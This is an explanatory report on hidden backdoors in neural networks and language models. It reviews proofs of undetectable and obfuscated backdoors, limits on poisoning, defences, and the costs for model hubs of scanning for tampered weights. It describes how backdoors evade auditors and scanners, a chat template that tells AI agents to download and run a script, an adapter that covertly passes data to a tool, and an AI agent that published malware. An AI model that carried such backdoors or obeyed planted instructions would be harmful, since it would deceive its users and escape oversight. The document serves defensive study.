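Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, tested how much expertise the attack requires. They built it with NumPy and SciPy, two free Python libraries, though they had to work out some steps that the 2022 paper did not specify. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models. This work suggests a good scientific programmer could build the backdoor without special cryptographic software. The test results are weaker evidence that nobody can detect it, because a few standard tests cannot rule out that a better test would.

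The 2022 white-box results apply only to networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer between the input and the output. This restriction also applies to a second construction, which uses a more common type of neuron and relies on a different hard problem, called sparse PCA. The random-features trigger is also easy to copy. Anyone who sees an input before and after the tamperer adds k can subtract one from the other to find k, then add it to any other input.

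Later work extends the approach to image models that people use in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hide a pattern under random noise in the weights of a trained classifier. They prove that distinguishing the result from a model with only the noise added is at least as hard as sparse PCA. On one standard image dataset, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also applies cryptographic ideas to modern image networks.

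An auditor who has the original model could compare the weights and see that somebody had added noise, but not whether the noise concealed anything. The auditor could reasonably reject the model unless the uploader had a good explanation.

### Obfuscating the whole network

Program obfuscation is a more general way to hide a signature check. It rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. Cryptographers use a kind called indistinguishability obfuscation here. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no feasible test can distinguish their obfuscated versions.

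In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues propose converting a trained network into a circuit of simple logic gates, obfuscating the circuit, and turning it back into a network. They prove that a developer who does this can include a white-box undetectable backdoor, regardless of how the original network was trained. As with the signature construction, seeing old triggers does not help anyone make new ones. In a language model, the trigger could be a message hidden in the wording of ordinary text (steganography).

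The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that its developer has also obfuscated. If honest developers didn't obfuscate their models, an auditor could reject every obfuscated one. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that developers might want obfuscation to protect trade secrets and private training data. Developers of openly released models seem less likely to want it, since they usually want people to study and adapt their models.

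Indistinguishability obfuscation is also far too inefficient for this purpose. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical and leave open whether less rigorous forms of obfuscation could produce a practical version.

Draguns and colleagues (2024) took a more direct approach by writing cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in current language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* explains that no feasible search can trigger the hidden behaviour, even with access to the weights. This would defeat trigger inversion. However, the construction is not fully white-box undetectable, so an auditor might still find signs of it in the weights.

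### When unlimited computing doesn't help

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that backdoors can be statistically undetectable in a class of deep networks. The first layer of these networks multiplies the input, a list of n whole numbers, by a matrix A with m rows and n columns. Since m is much smaller than n, this layer compresses the input. The entries of A are drawn at random from a normal distribution, and training never changes them.

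A malicious trainer chooses a secret list z, with every entry either +1 or −1, and then draws A at random on the condition that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The later layers therefore receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x, so the model gives almost the same output for both.

The strength of the backdoor measures its advantage over what other people can do. It is the smallest difference in outputs that anyone without z can feasibly find between two different inputs, divided by the largest difference that adding z can cause. If logarithmic and other factors are ignored, the theorem gives

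distance between clean and backdoored models ≈ √(m/n)

strength ≈ 2^(n/m)

If the first layer compresses its input by a factor of 100, then n/m = 100. The distance is √(1/100) = 0.1, and the strength is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If half the models contained backdoors, an auditor with unlimited computing power would be right about 55% of the time. Reducing that to 50.5% would require compression by a factor of 10,000, which could discard a lot of information the model needs.

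The backdoor leaves a small trace. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the squares of all the entries in a clean matrix A have an expected total of mn, or 1,000,000. In the backdoored matrix, each row has almost no component in the direction of z, which lowers the expected total by about 1 per row, or 100 altogether. But the total for a clean matrix normally varies by about √(2mn) = 1,414, so a shortfall of 100 is hard to notice. An auditor using this test would be correct about 51.4% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test can do much better.

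The demonstration on pictures of clothing used weaker compression, from 784 numbers to 256. This makes √(m/n) about 0.57, so the formula would allow an auditor to be right up to 79% of the time. The demonstration shows that a network of this kind can work and carry the backdoor, but it gives little evidence that the backdoor is undetectable at that size.

The theorem has three architectural constraints:

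- The first layer must be a fixed, compressing matrix of normally distributed random numbers.
- The remaining layers must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they can neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink the difference between two inputs.
- The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range.

Current language models do not satisfy the first two. They start with a table that gives each token a list of numbers, and training changes this table. Their later layers can greatly shrink differences, for example by rescaling a list of numbers, which discards its original magnitude. Text does consist of whole-number token codes, but adding 1 to a code gives an unrelated token, so adding z would turn a sentence into nonsense.

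The backdoor also gives the attacker only limited control. He can change an input without changing the output much, which might get an altered image past a filter that had accepted the original, but he can't choose what the model outputs.

Only the backdoor's strength depends on the hardness of lattice problems. If someone found a fast way to solve them, others might produce the same kind of matching inputs, but the clean and backdoored models would remain just as hard to tell apart. Even finding a list like z would not prove tampering, because clean matrices of this kind usually also have such lists.

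Bogdanov and colleagues assume that problems on general lattices are hard, so an algorithm that worked only on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity, would not directly undermine this assumption. A fast algorithm for general lattices would do more damage to the random-features backdoor of 2022, because its undetectability depends on lattice problems being hard. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that people without that backdoor's secret key can efficiently find changes to an input that work even better than those made with the key.

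### What poisoned labels cannot teach

An attacker who poisons training data can't write a signature check into the weights. The model has to learn from examples which inputs are triggers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) uses this constraint to prove a limit on such attacks.

Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker supplies m labelled examples, (x₁, V(x₁)) to (xₘ, V(xₘ)), and an ordinary training program produces a model from them. Let h(x) be 1 if the model shows the hidden behaviour on x and 0 otherwise. If the backdoor fails on at most 3% of triggers and activates on at most 3% of other inputs, then h agrees with V at least 97% of the time, so the training program has learned the trigger rule from m examples.

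A defender with m labelled examples of the same kind can run the same program and learn the rule equally well. Conversely, poisoning cannot install a rule that no feasible program can learn from examples, such as checking a secret-key code. Keeping the key secret doesn't help the attacker, because the model can learn about the key only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the program multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results. The input was a trigger if dividing that sum by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512.

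With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs. Defenders' models, trained on the same number of examples, identified triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under the hard rule, both groups of models performed at chance, between 48% and 51%. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples but did not generalise. A list of 16 numbers is too short to be cryptographically secure, so this result reflects what ordinary fine-tuning can learn.

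Kaneko also tried rules that required several chosen strings to appear together. As the number of strings rose from one to ten, the number of examples needed rose similarly for attackers and defenders. The two sides also performed similarly on three published attacks with triggers based on grammar, writing style or word choice. Attackers' accuracy averaged 79% to 90%, and defenders' averaged 80% to 88%.

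The defender must first obtain examples of triggered inputs, which is usually the hard part. An auditor could probably spot the trigger by reading the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments, but wouldn't have those documents if given only the finished model.

In one test, Kaneko used trigger inversion to find the examples. With one or two required strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With ten required strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the exact payload as its target, which a real auditor often wouldn't know. The theorem rules out a cryptographic barrier to reconstructing the trigger rule, but it doesn't make a first trigger easy to find.

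### Checking one input at a time

A defender may only need to recognise a backdoor's trigger when someone uses it, rather than decide whether the whole model contains a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game between an attacker and a defender.

The attacker chooses a yes-or-no function f from a known class of functions and a distribution of ordinary inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces f with another function from the class, f*. The two functions must give different answers on the trigger but may differ on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender is equally likely to receive f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which pair it received.

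The random trigger matters because an attacker who could choose it could start with a function that already had an odd exception and remove that exception. The defender then could not tell which function was the original. Real attackers choose their triggers, so the defender in the game has an advantage that an auditor may not have.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how flexible its functions are. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1. For any one number, some t gives yes and another gives no, but for any two different numbers, no t gives yes for the smaller and no for the larger.

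Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's chance of losing is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, up to the 50% chance of a coin toss. The defender can therefore win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. In a simple class, a function with an isolated exception looks unnatural. The defender can learn several new functions from f*'s answers to random ordinary inputs and take their majority vote on the suspicious input. If the vote disagrees with f*, the input is probably the trigger.

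A network with billions of weights has a VC dimension at least in the billions. The guarantee would help only if the backdoor affected far less than one ordinary input in a billion. A secret trigger might well be that rare, but the defense could still take too long to be feasible.

When computing power is limited, any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. But if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, the class of all reasonably small logic circuits has no efficient defence, because the attacker can obfuscate the exception.

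Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. Suppose every yes-or-no input is equally likely and the backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). The trigger must then follow a path of at least 20 questions in either the original tree or the altered one. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input follows a path that long less than 0.1% of the time. The defender can therefore run the tree once on each input and reject any that follows such a long path. Nobody has found a comparably simple test for neural networks.

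### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Another approach is to remove a hidden change without having to find it, which *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares to washing germs off one's hands without seeing them. The defender never runs the model directly on the suspicious input.

Suppose a model estimates a quantity that follows a straight-line rule, such as a price that depends on the weight of each ingredient. To get an estimate for an input that could be a trigger, a user picks two random inputs on a straight line with it, gets the model's estimates for those two, and extends the line through them to the original input. Each random input, taken alone, has the same distribution as ordinary inputs, on which the model is usually accurate. The user repeats this several times and takes the median, so that a few bad answers have little effect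 on the final estimate.

The number of questions doesn't depend on how many numbers each input contains, but small errors can grow. For inputs of 100 numbers, the basic version's guarantee allows errors to grow by a factor of 20 × 100, so errors of up to 0.001 could become errors of up to 2. An improved version reduces this growth under extra assumptions about the noise in the data.

These methods require the correct answers to follow a known kind of pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cover rules close to a straight line or a polynomial, and some yes-or-no rules, including small decision trees. Language has no comparable rule for deriving the right answer to one prompt from the answers to other, random prompts, so the proofs don't extend to language models.

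Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had earlier proposed adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This can cancel a trigger that changes the input only slightly. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can use a larger change, and adding more noise in response makes the model less accurate for everyone.

### Which tamperers the proofs cover

The random-features and statistical constructions are useful mainly to a malicious trainer, who generates the random first layer. Someone who secretly controlled the random number generator during an honest developer's training run could also plant these backdoors, and the developer would then release the compromised model as its own. In both cases, as in the proofs, no clean original exists.

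A redistributor or intruder who alters a published model gets much less protection. No theorem shows that he can change a file without changing its digest, or hide the weight difference from an auditor who has a trusted reference. He could add a signature check to a model and offer the model only through an online service, where users never see the weights. If he shares the weights, he could use the method of Choudhary and colleagues to hide the purpose of a change to an image classifier, but not the change itself.

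There is no comparable proof for fine-tuned or edited language models. Attackers evaded Khilar's audit completely in some tests, but another method might still detect the same backdoors.

Kaneko's theorem covers attacks that only poison labelled training examples, including the fine-tuning attacks on language models described earlier, even if the attacker is the trainer. It doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, choose the training program's random numbers, or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key. A malicious trainer can do all three and so avoid the limits that apply to someone who only supplies data.

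## How do the costs compare across many models and many users?

An AI agent can plant a backdoor for under $30, and scanning a mid-sized model takes about 60 cents of computing. But a model hub has to scan every model it hosts, while a tamperer pays only for the ones they alter. At that scale, investigating false alarms could easily cost the hub more than the scanning.

### What each side pays

Suppose a hub scans N models, and a fraction p of them hide a harmful change. The scanner flags a fraction d of the altered models and a fraction f of the clean ones. If a scan costs s, an investigation costs c, and each altered model that gets through causes an average loss of L, the total cost to the hub and its users is

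Ns + N[pd + (1 − p)f]c + Np(1 − d)L

The three terms are the cost of scanning, the cost of investigating alarms and the losses from altered models that the scanner missed.

The tamperer pays C to make the change and D to get people to use the altered copy. If he has a chance q of being caught, gains G when nobody catches him and loses F when somebody does, the attack is worthwhile for him when

(1 − q)G > C + D + qF

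C is the price of the edit or fine-tuning run. D and F are harder to estimate and depend on the attacker. F may be close to zero for a criminal with an anonymous account, which costs almost nothing to replace, and very large for a company that sells models under its own name.

### Why most alarms would be false

Take a million models, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, hide a harmful change. Assume that the scanner detects 88% of them, about the share that Microsoft's scanner caught in its main test, and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It then produces

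1,000 × 0.88 = 880 real alarms

999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 false alarms

Only 880 of the 10,870 alarms, or about 8%, are real, and the scanner misses 120 altered models.

Scanning costs $600,000 at 60 cents per scan. If each alarm takes two and a half hours to investigate at $60 an hour, or $150 per alarm, the investigations cost another $1.63 million. The hub pays about $2,500 for each altered model it finds, while making all 1,000 altered copies would cost the tamperers at most $30,000. The $150 estimate may be too low, because an investigator can't prove that a clean model has no backdoor and has to decide when to stop looking.

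Systems that watch computer networks for break-ins have the same problem. Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate limits their usefulness, because attacks are much rarer than ordinary activity.

A detector's test results can therefore look much better than its performance on a hub. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports 97% detection accuracy and under 2% false positives on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. If the detector finds 97 of the 100 poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 8 of the 400 clean ones, 92% of its alarms are correct. With the same error rates on a hub where one adapter in a thousand is poisoned, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct.

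### A better detector or a shorter list

The table shows how the result for a million models changes when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Cost per altered model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 880 | 9,990 | 8% | $2,500 |
| Scanner detects every altered model | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% | $2,200 |
| False positive rate is 0.1% | 880 | 999 | 47% | $1,000 |
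| A second, independent scanner checks flagged models | 774 | 100 | 89% | $950 |
| Digests clear 90% of clean models before the scan | 880 | 999 | 47% | $390 |
| Only 10 models are altered | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | $240,000 |

Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its value raises the share of alarms that are real from 8% to 47%, while detecting every altered model barely changes it. Adding a second scanner raises the share even more if its errors are unrelated to the first one's, but in practice both may well flag the same unusual, harmless models. The second scanner also misses 106 altered models that the first one detected.

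Comparing digests before scanning for backdoors is the cheapest improvement. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face's 226,310 GGUF repositories hold 2.56 petabytes of weights. At 2 gigabytes a second, one processor core could hash all of them in 356 hours, for about $18. Scanning one model from each repository for backdoors would cost about $136,000. But few redistributors record enough detail for anyone to verify a compressed copy by its digest.

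The last row matters most for deciding whether to scan at all, because nobody knows how many models have hidden changes. If 1,000 in a million do, and scanning prevents the losses they would cause, scanning pays for itself when those losses average more than $2,500 per altered model. If only ten do, the average would have to exceed $240,000.

A hub can also scan only its most downloaded models. theCUBE Research reports that 1.5% of model repositories on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of downloads. Hugging Face had 2.96 million model repositories in August 2026, so 1.5% is about 44,000 models. Scanning them and investigating the alarms would cost about $99,000, compared with $6.6 million for the whole hub.

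This saves money, but 92% of the alarms would still be false if popular models were altered as often as others. To raise the share of real alarms, the hub has to choose models that are more likely to be altered, such as those from new accounts with names similar to a well-known publisher's. If 2% of these models were altered, 64% of the alarms would be real.

### What attackers have done so far

The 0.1% in these calculations is an assumption, and public evidence suggests the real figure is lower. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found no public evidence as of July that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. This finding, like the TrojAI teams' failure to find a coordinated attack, is only moderately reassuring because current detectors miss many backdoors.

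Openly altered weights are common. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counts more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Hidden changes to weights are known mainly from demonstrations like PoisonGPT. Red Hat (2026) reproduced a demonstration in which a LoRA adapter made a model secretly pass made-up pharmaceutical data to a tool while writing a normal reply. The tool only saved the data to a local file.

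The confirmed criminal cases involve code or templates packaged with a model. In the smaller of the two campaigns that Düzgün found, when a message contained "What is", a chat template inserted a false system instruction telling any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. To a user, this would have looked much like a backdoor with a very common trigger, but the weights were unaltered.

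The larger campaign shows why hubs have to scan models again after every update. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account created 14 repositories on 22 November, including 12 empty ones named after models people expected soon. The two real models had clean chat templates at first. The attacker replaced the templates on 26 November, after people had begun downloading the files.

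A campaign in autumn 2026 gives a rough idea of what attackers earn. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, posing as small test versions of the Qwen2 model. The most popular had 28,412 downloads and contained no model. If a user allowed the repository's code to run, it installed a cryptocurrency miner. After Hugging Face removed the first group of accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

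Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. The fakes had over 32,000 downloads in total, or about 16 cents per download. At that rate, a $30 backdoor would need about 190 downloads to pay for itself, and theCUBE Research found that 85.6% of models get fewer than 200 in their lifetime. Attackers who want money have little reason to alter weights as long as a script brings in the same income more reliably. For a spy who wants access to one company, a single download could be worth the cost.

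AI agents may also reduce the cost of attacks on a model's packaging. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an agent that published a fake Llama model with password-stealing code. The code ran on the agent's machine 14 seconds after the upload and exposed the operator's credentials. Hugging Face disabled all 13 related repositories the same day, and the security company JFrog found no sign that the code had reached a real victim.

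### What hubs scan for

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file for malware each time someone changes a repository. Outside companies also scan its public models. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company's Guardian program had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories.

Guardian looks mainly for code that could run when someone loads or uses a model, because some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain instructions as well as weights. It also looks for archives that write files to unexpected places and for "architectural" backdoors, which are in the model's sequence of calculations instead of its weights. None of these checks would detect PoisonGPT's false answer or a backdoor planted by fine-tuning.

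By that date, Guardian had identified 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. It flags any code that could run on a user's computer, whether or not the code looks malicious. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of over a million models. At that rate, 1.41 million repositories would contain about 560 malicious models. Even if Guardian flagged all of them, they would make up only about 1% of the models it flagged. The two companies used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests false alarms are already a problem in the easier task of looking for dangerous code.

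The hub's scanners also miss attacks. According to Antipov, they missed the cryptocurrency campaign because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not detect what the Python code was doing. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners also did not flag the two models in Düzgün's larger campaign.

Hugging Face gained about 530,000 model repositories between January and August 2026, or roughly 2,500 a day. If a scan for altered weights had a 1% false positive rate, new models alone would produce 25 false alarms a day, enough to occupy eight investigators full time. Repositories have about three versions each, according to Guardian's figures, so scanning every version would require about 25 investigators.

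### The case that attackers have the advantage

Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, argued in 2001 that even a weak attacker can beat a much stronger defender. He imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a tester a billion hours to find on average. Testers therefore find one bug for every 1,000 hours of work. An attacker who works 1,000 hours a year finds one, and a defender with 10 million hours finds 10,000. The defender has still found only 1% of the bugs, so there is a 99% chance that the attacker's bug is not among them. (The paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but these figures do not follow from the stated rates.)

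Similarly, a tamperer can choose any trigger, topic or layer, while an auditor who doesn't know his choice has to check as many as possible. Anderson described ways to reduce the defender's disadvantage, including a single fix that removes many bugs at once. Checking a digest does much the same for a copy of a model that is supposed to be unmodified, because it reveals any edit. Auditors have no equivalent check for a fine-tuned model.

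If a scanner is public, the tamperer can also run it on his own copy of the model before uploading anything. If each new attempt had an independent 12% chance of passing, as the test of Microsoft's scanner suggests, he would need about eight attempts. Each would cost $1 for fine-tuning and 60 cents for the scan, for a total of about $13. The attempts may not be independent, since a scanner could catch one kind of backdoor every time, but then he could switch to another kind.

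If every tamperer practised this way, the detection rate would fall towards zero while the false positive rate stayed at 1%, and almost every alarm would be false. A hub could keep part of its scanner secret, but if it shows a warning on flagged models, a tamperer can still learn from the results by uploading trial versions under different accounts. Delaying the results would slow him down but would leave some users unprotected in the meantime.

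### The case that defenders have the advantage

Defenders can share their work. Suppose a thorough audit of a popular model costs $1,000 and 10,000 companies use that model. If each company did its own audit, they would spend $10 million in total. If they split the cost of one audit, each would pay ten cents. The auditor only has to publish the file's digest with the results, so that each company can check that it has the same file.

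Sharing works well because downloads are concentrated. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of all Hugging Face downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Scanning those models would cost about $1,700 and produce about 29 false alarms. But downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Longpre and colleagues point out that automatic software keeps downloading some old models that hardly anyone uses, so a hub should give more weight to recent models.

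This concentration also creates attractive targets. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the largest share of downloads, 16.4%, went to lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6%. Auditing lmstudio-community's files would protect many users, but an intruder who took over the account could reach the same users without having to build an audience.

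New derivatives of popular models are also few enough to check. Constellation Research cites a Hugging Face report of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. Scanning 210 models each day would cost $126 a day and produce about two false alarms daily. An auditor using Khilar's method would need only one set of clean fine-tunes for each version of Qwen.

A tamperer who does not take over a popular account has to persuade people to use his copy. Impersonating a known publisher or offering an uncensored model can bring in thousands of downloads, but popularity also attracts scrutiny. Düzgün found the larger campaign within five days of its first upload. A tamperer targeting a single company may avoid this scrutiny by sending it a model directly, and the company then has to rely on its own audit.

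A hub that keeps old versions of models can also rescan them whenever researchers invent a better detection method, so the tamperer has to evade future detectors as well as present ones. Rescanning won't undo past harm, but it can limit how long a backdoor stays in use.

In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects to the saying that attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders have to be perfect. Finding and fixing bugs is only part of a security team's job, and Gaynor argues that imperfect defenses still have value. For example, if a company's audit misses a backdoor, the company can still limit the damage by requiring a person to approve any payment the model makes.

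### Who has a reason to pay

A shared audit may not happen even if it would save everyone money, because each company would prefer that another pay for it. In one economic model that Anderson and Moore review in *The Economics of Information Security*, security depends on everyone's combined effort, and the party that gains most relative to its costs does all the work while the others benefit for free. For a popular AI model, that party might be a large cloud company that offers it to thousands of customers, but if an AI model has many small users, there may be no one who gains enough to pay for the audit.

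Security also tends to fail when the people who could prevent an attack do not suffer its consequences. Anderson and Moore compare American banks, which generally had to refund disputed card payments, with British banks, which often avoided refunds by claiming that their systems were secure. British banks spent more on security but had more fraud, apparently because their staff had become careless.

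A model hub could scan models most cheaply because it already has the files and each account's history. But most of the losses from tampering fall on the people who download the models, or on others who never chose them. For example, if a backdoored coding model adds security flaws to a company's software, the company's customers may suffer the most. A hub has some reason to protect its reputation, but that is likely to matter less for weights than for obvious malware, because users may never find out that a model harmed them.

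Buyers' inability to judge quality makes this worse. Anderson and Moore use the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 50 good used cars, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart and won't pay $2,000 for a car that may be bad, so owners of good cars refuse to sell and the price falls to about $1,000. Likewise, if users can't tell a carefully audited model from any other, a publisher gains little by paying for an audit.

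Certificates could solve this, but they can also mislead. Anderson and Moore cite Benjamin Edelman's finding that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those certified by one large company. Dishonest sites had more reason to buy a certificate, and sites could look for a lenient certifier. Semgrep recommends independent auditors for AI models. If publishers choose and pay those auditors, the same could happen with models.

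Government guidance has so far dealt more with where a model comes from than with hidden behaviour. In 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, recommended that developers supply hashes or signatures with their models and organisations verify a model's integrity and origin before using it. In its voluntary code of practice on AI security, published in January 2025, the UK government also asks developers to release hashes for the model components they share.

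In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government told NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to assess AI systems from rival countries for risks including backdoors. In its evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September, CAISI tested, among other things, how readily they followed malicious instructions and whether they repeated Chinese government positions. Tests like these would probably miss a backdoor with a secret trigger. None of these documents makes a hub or publisher pay for harm from an altered model, so they do little to change who has a reason to look for tampering.
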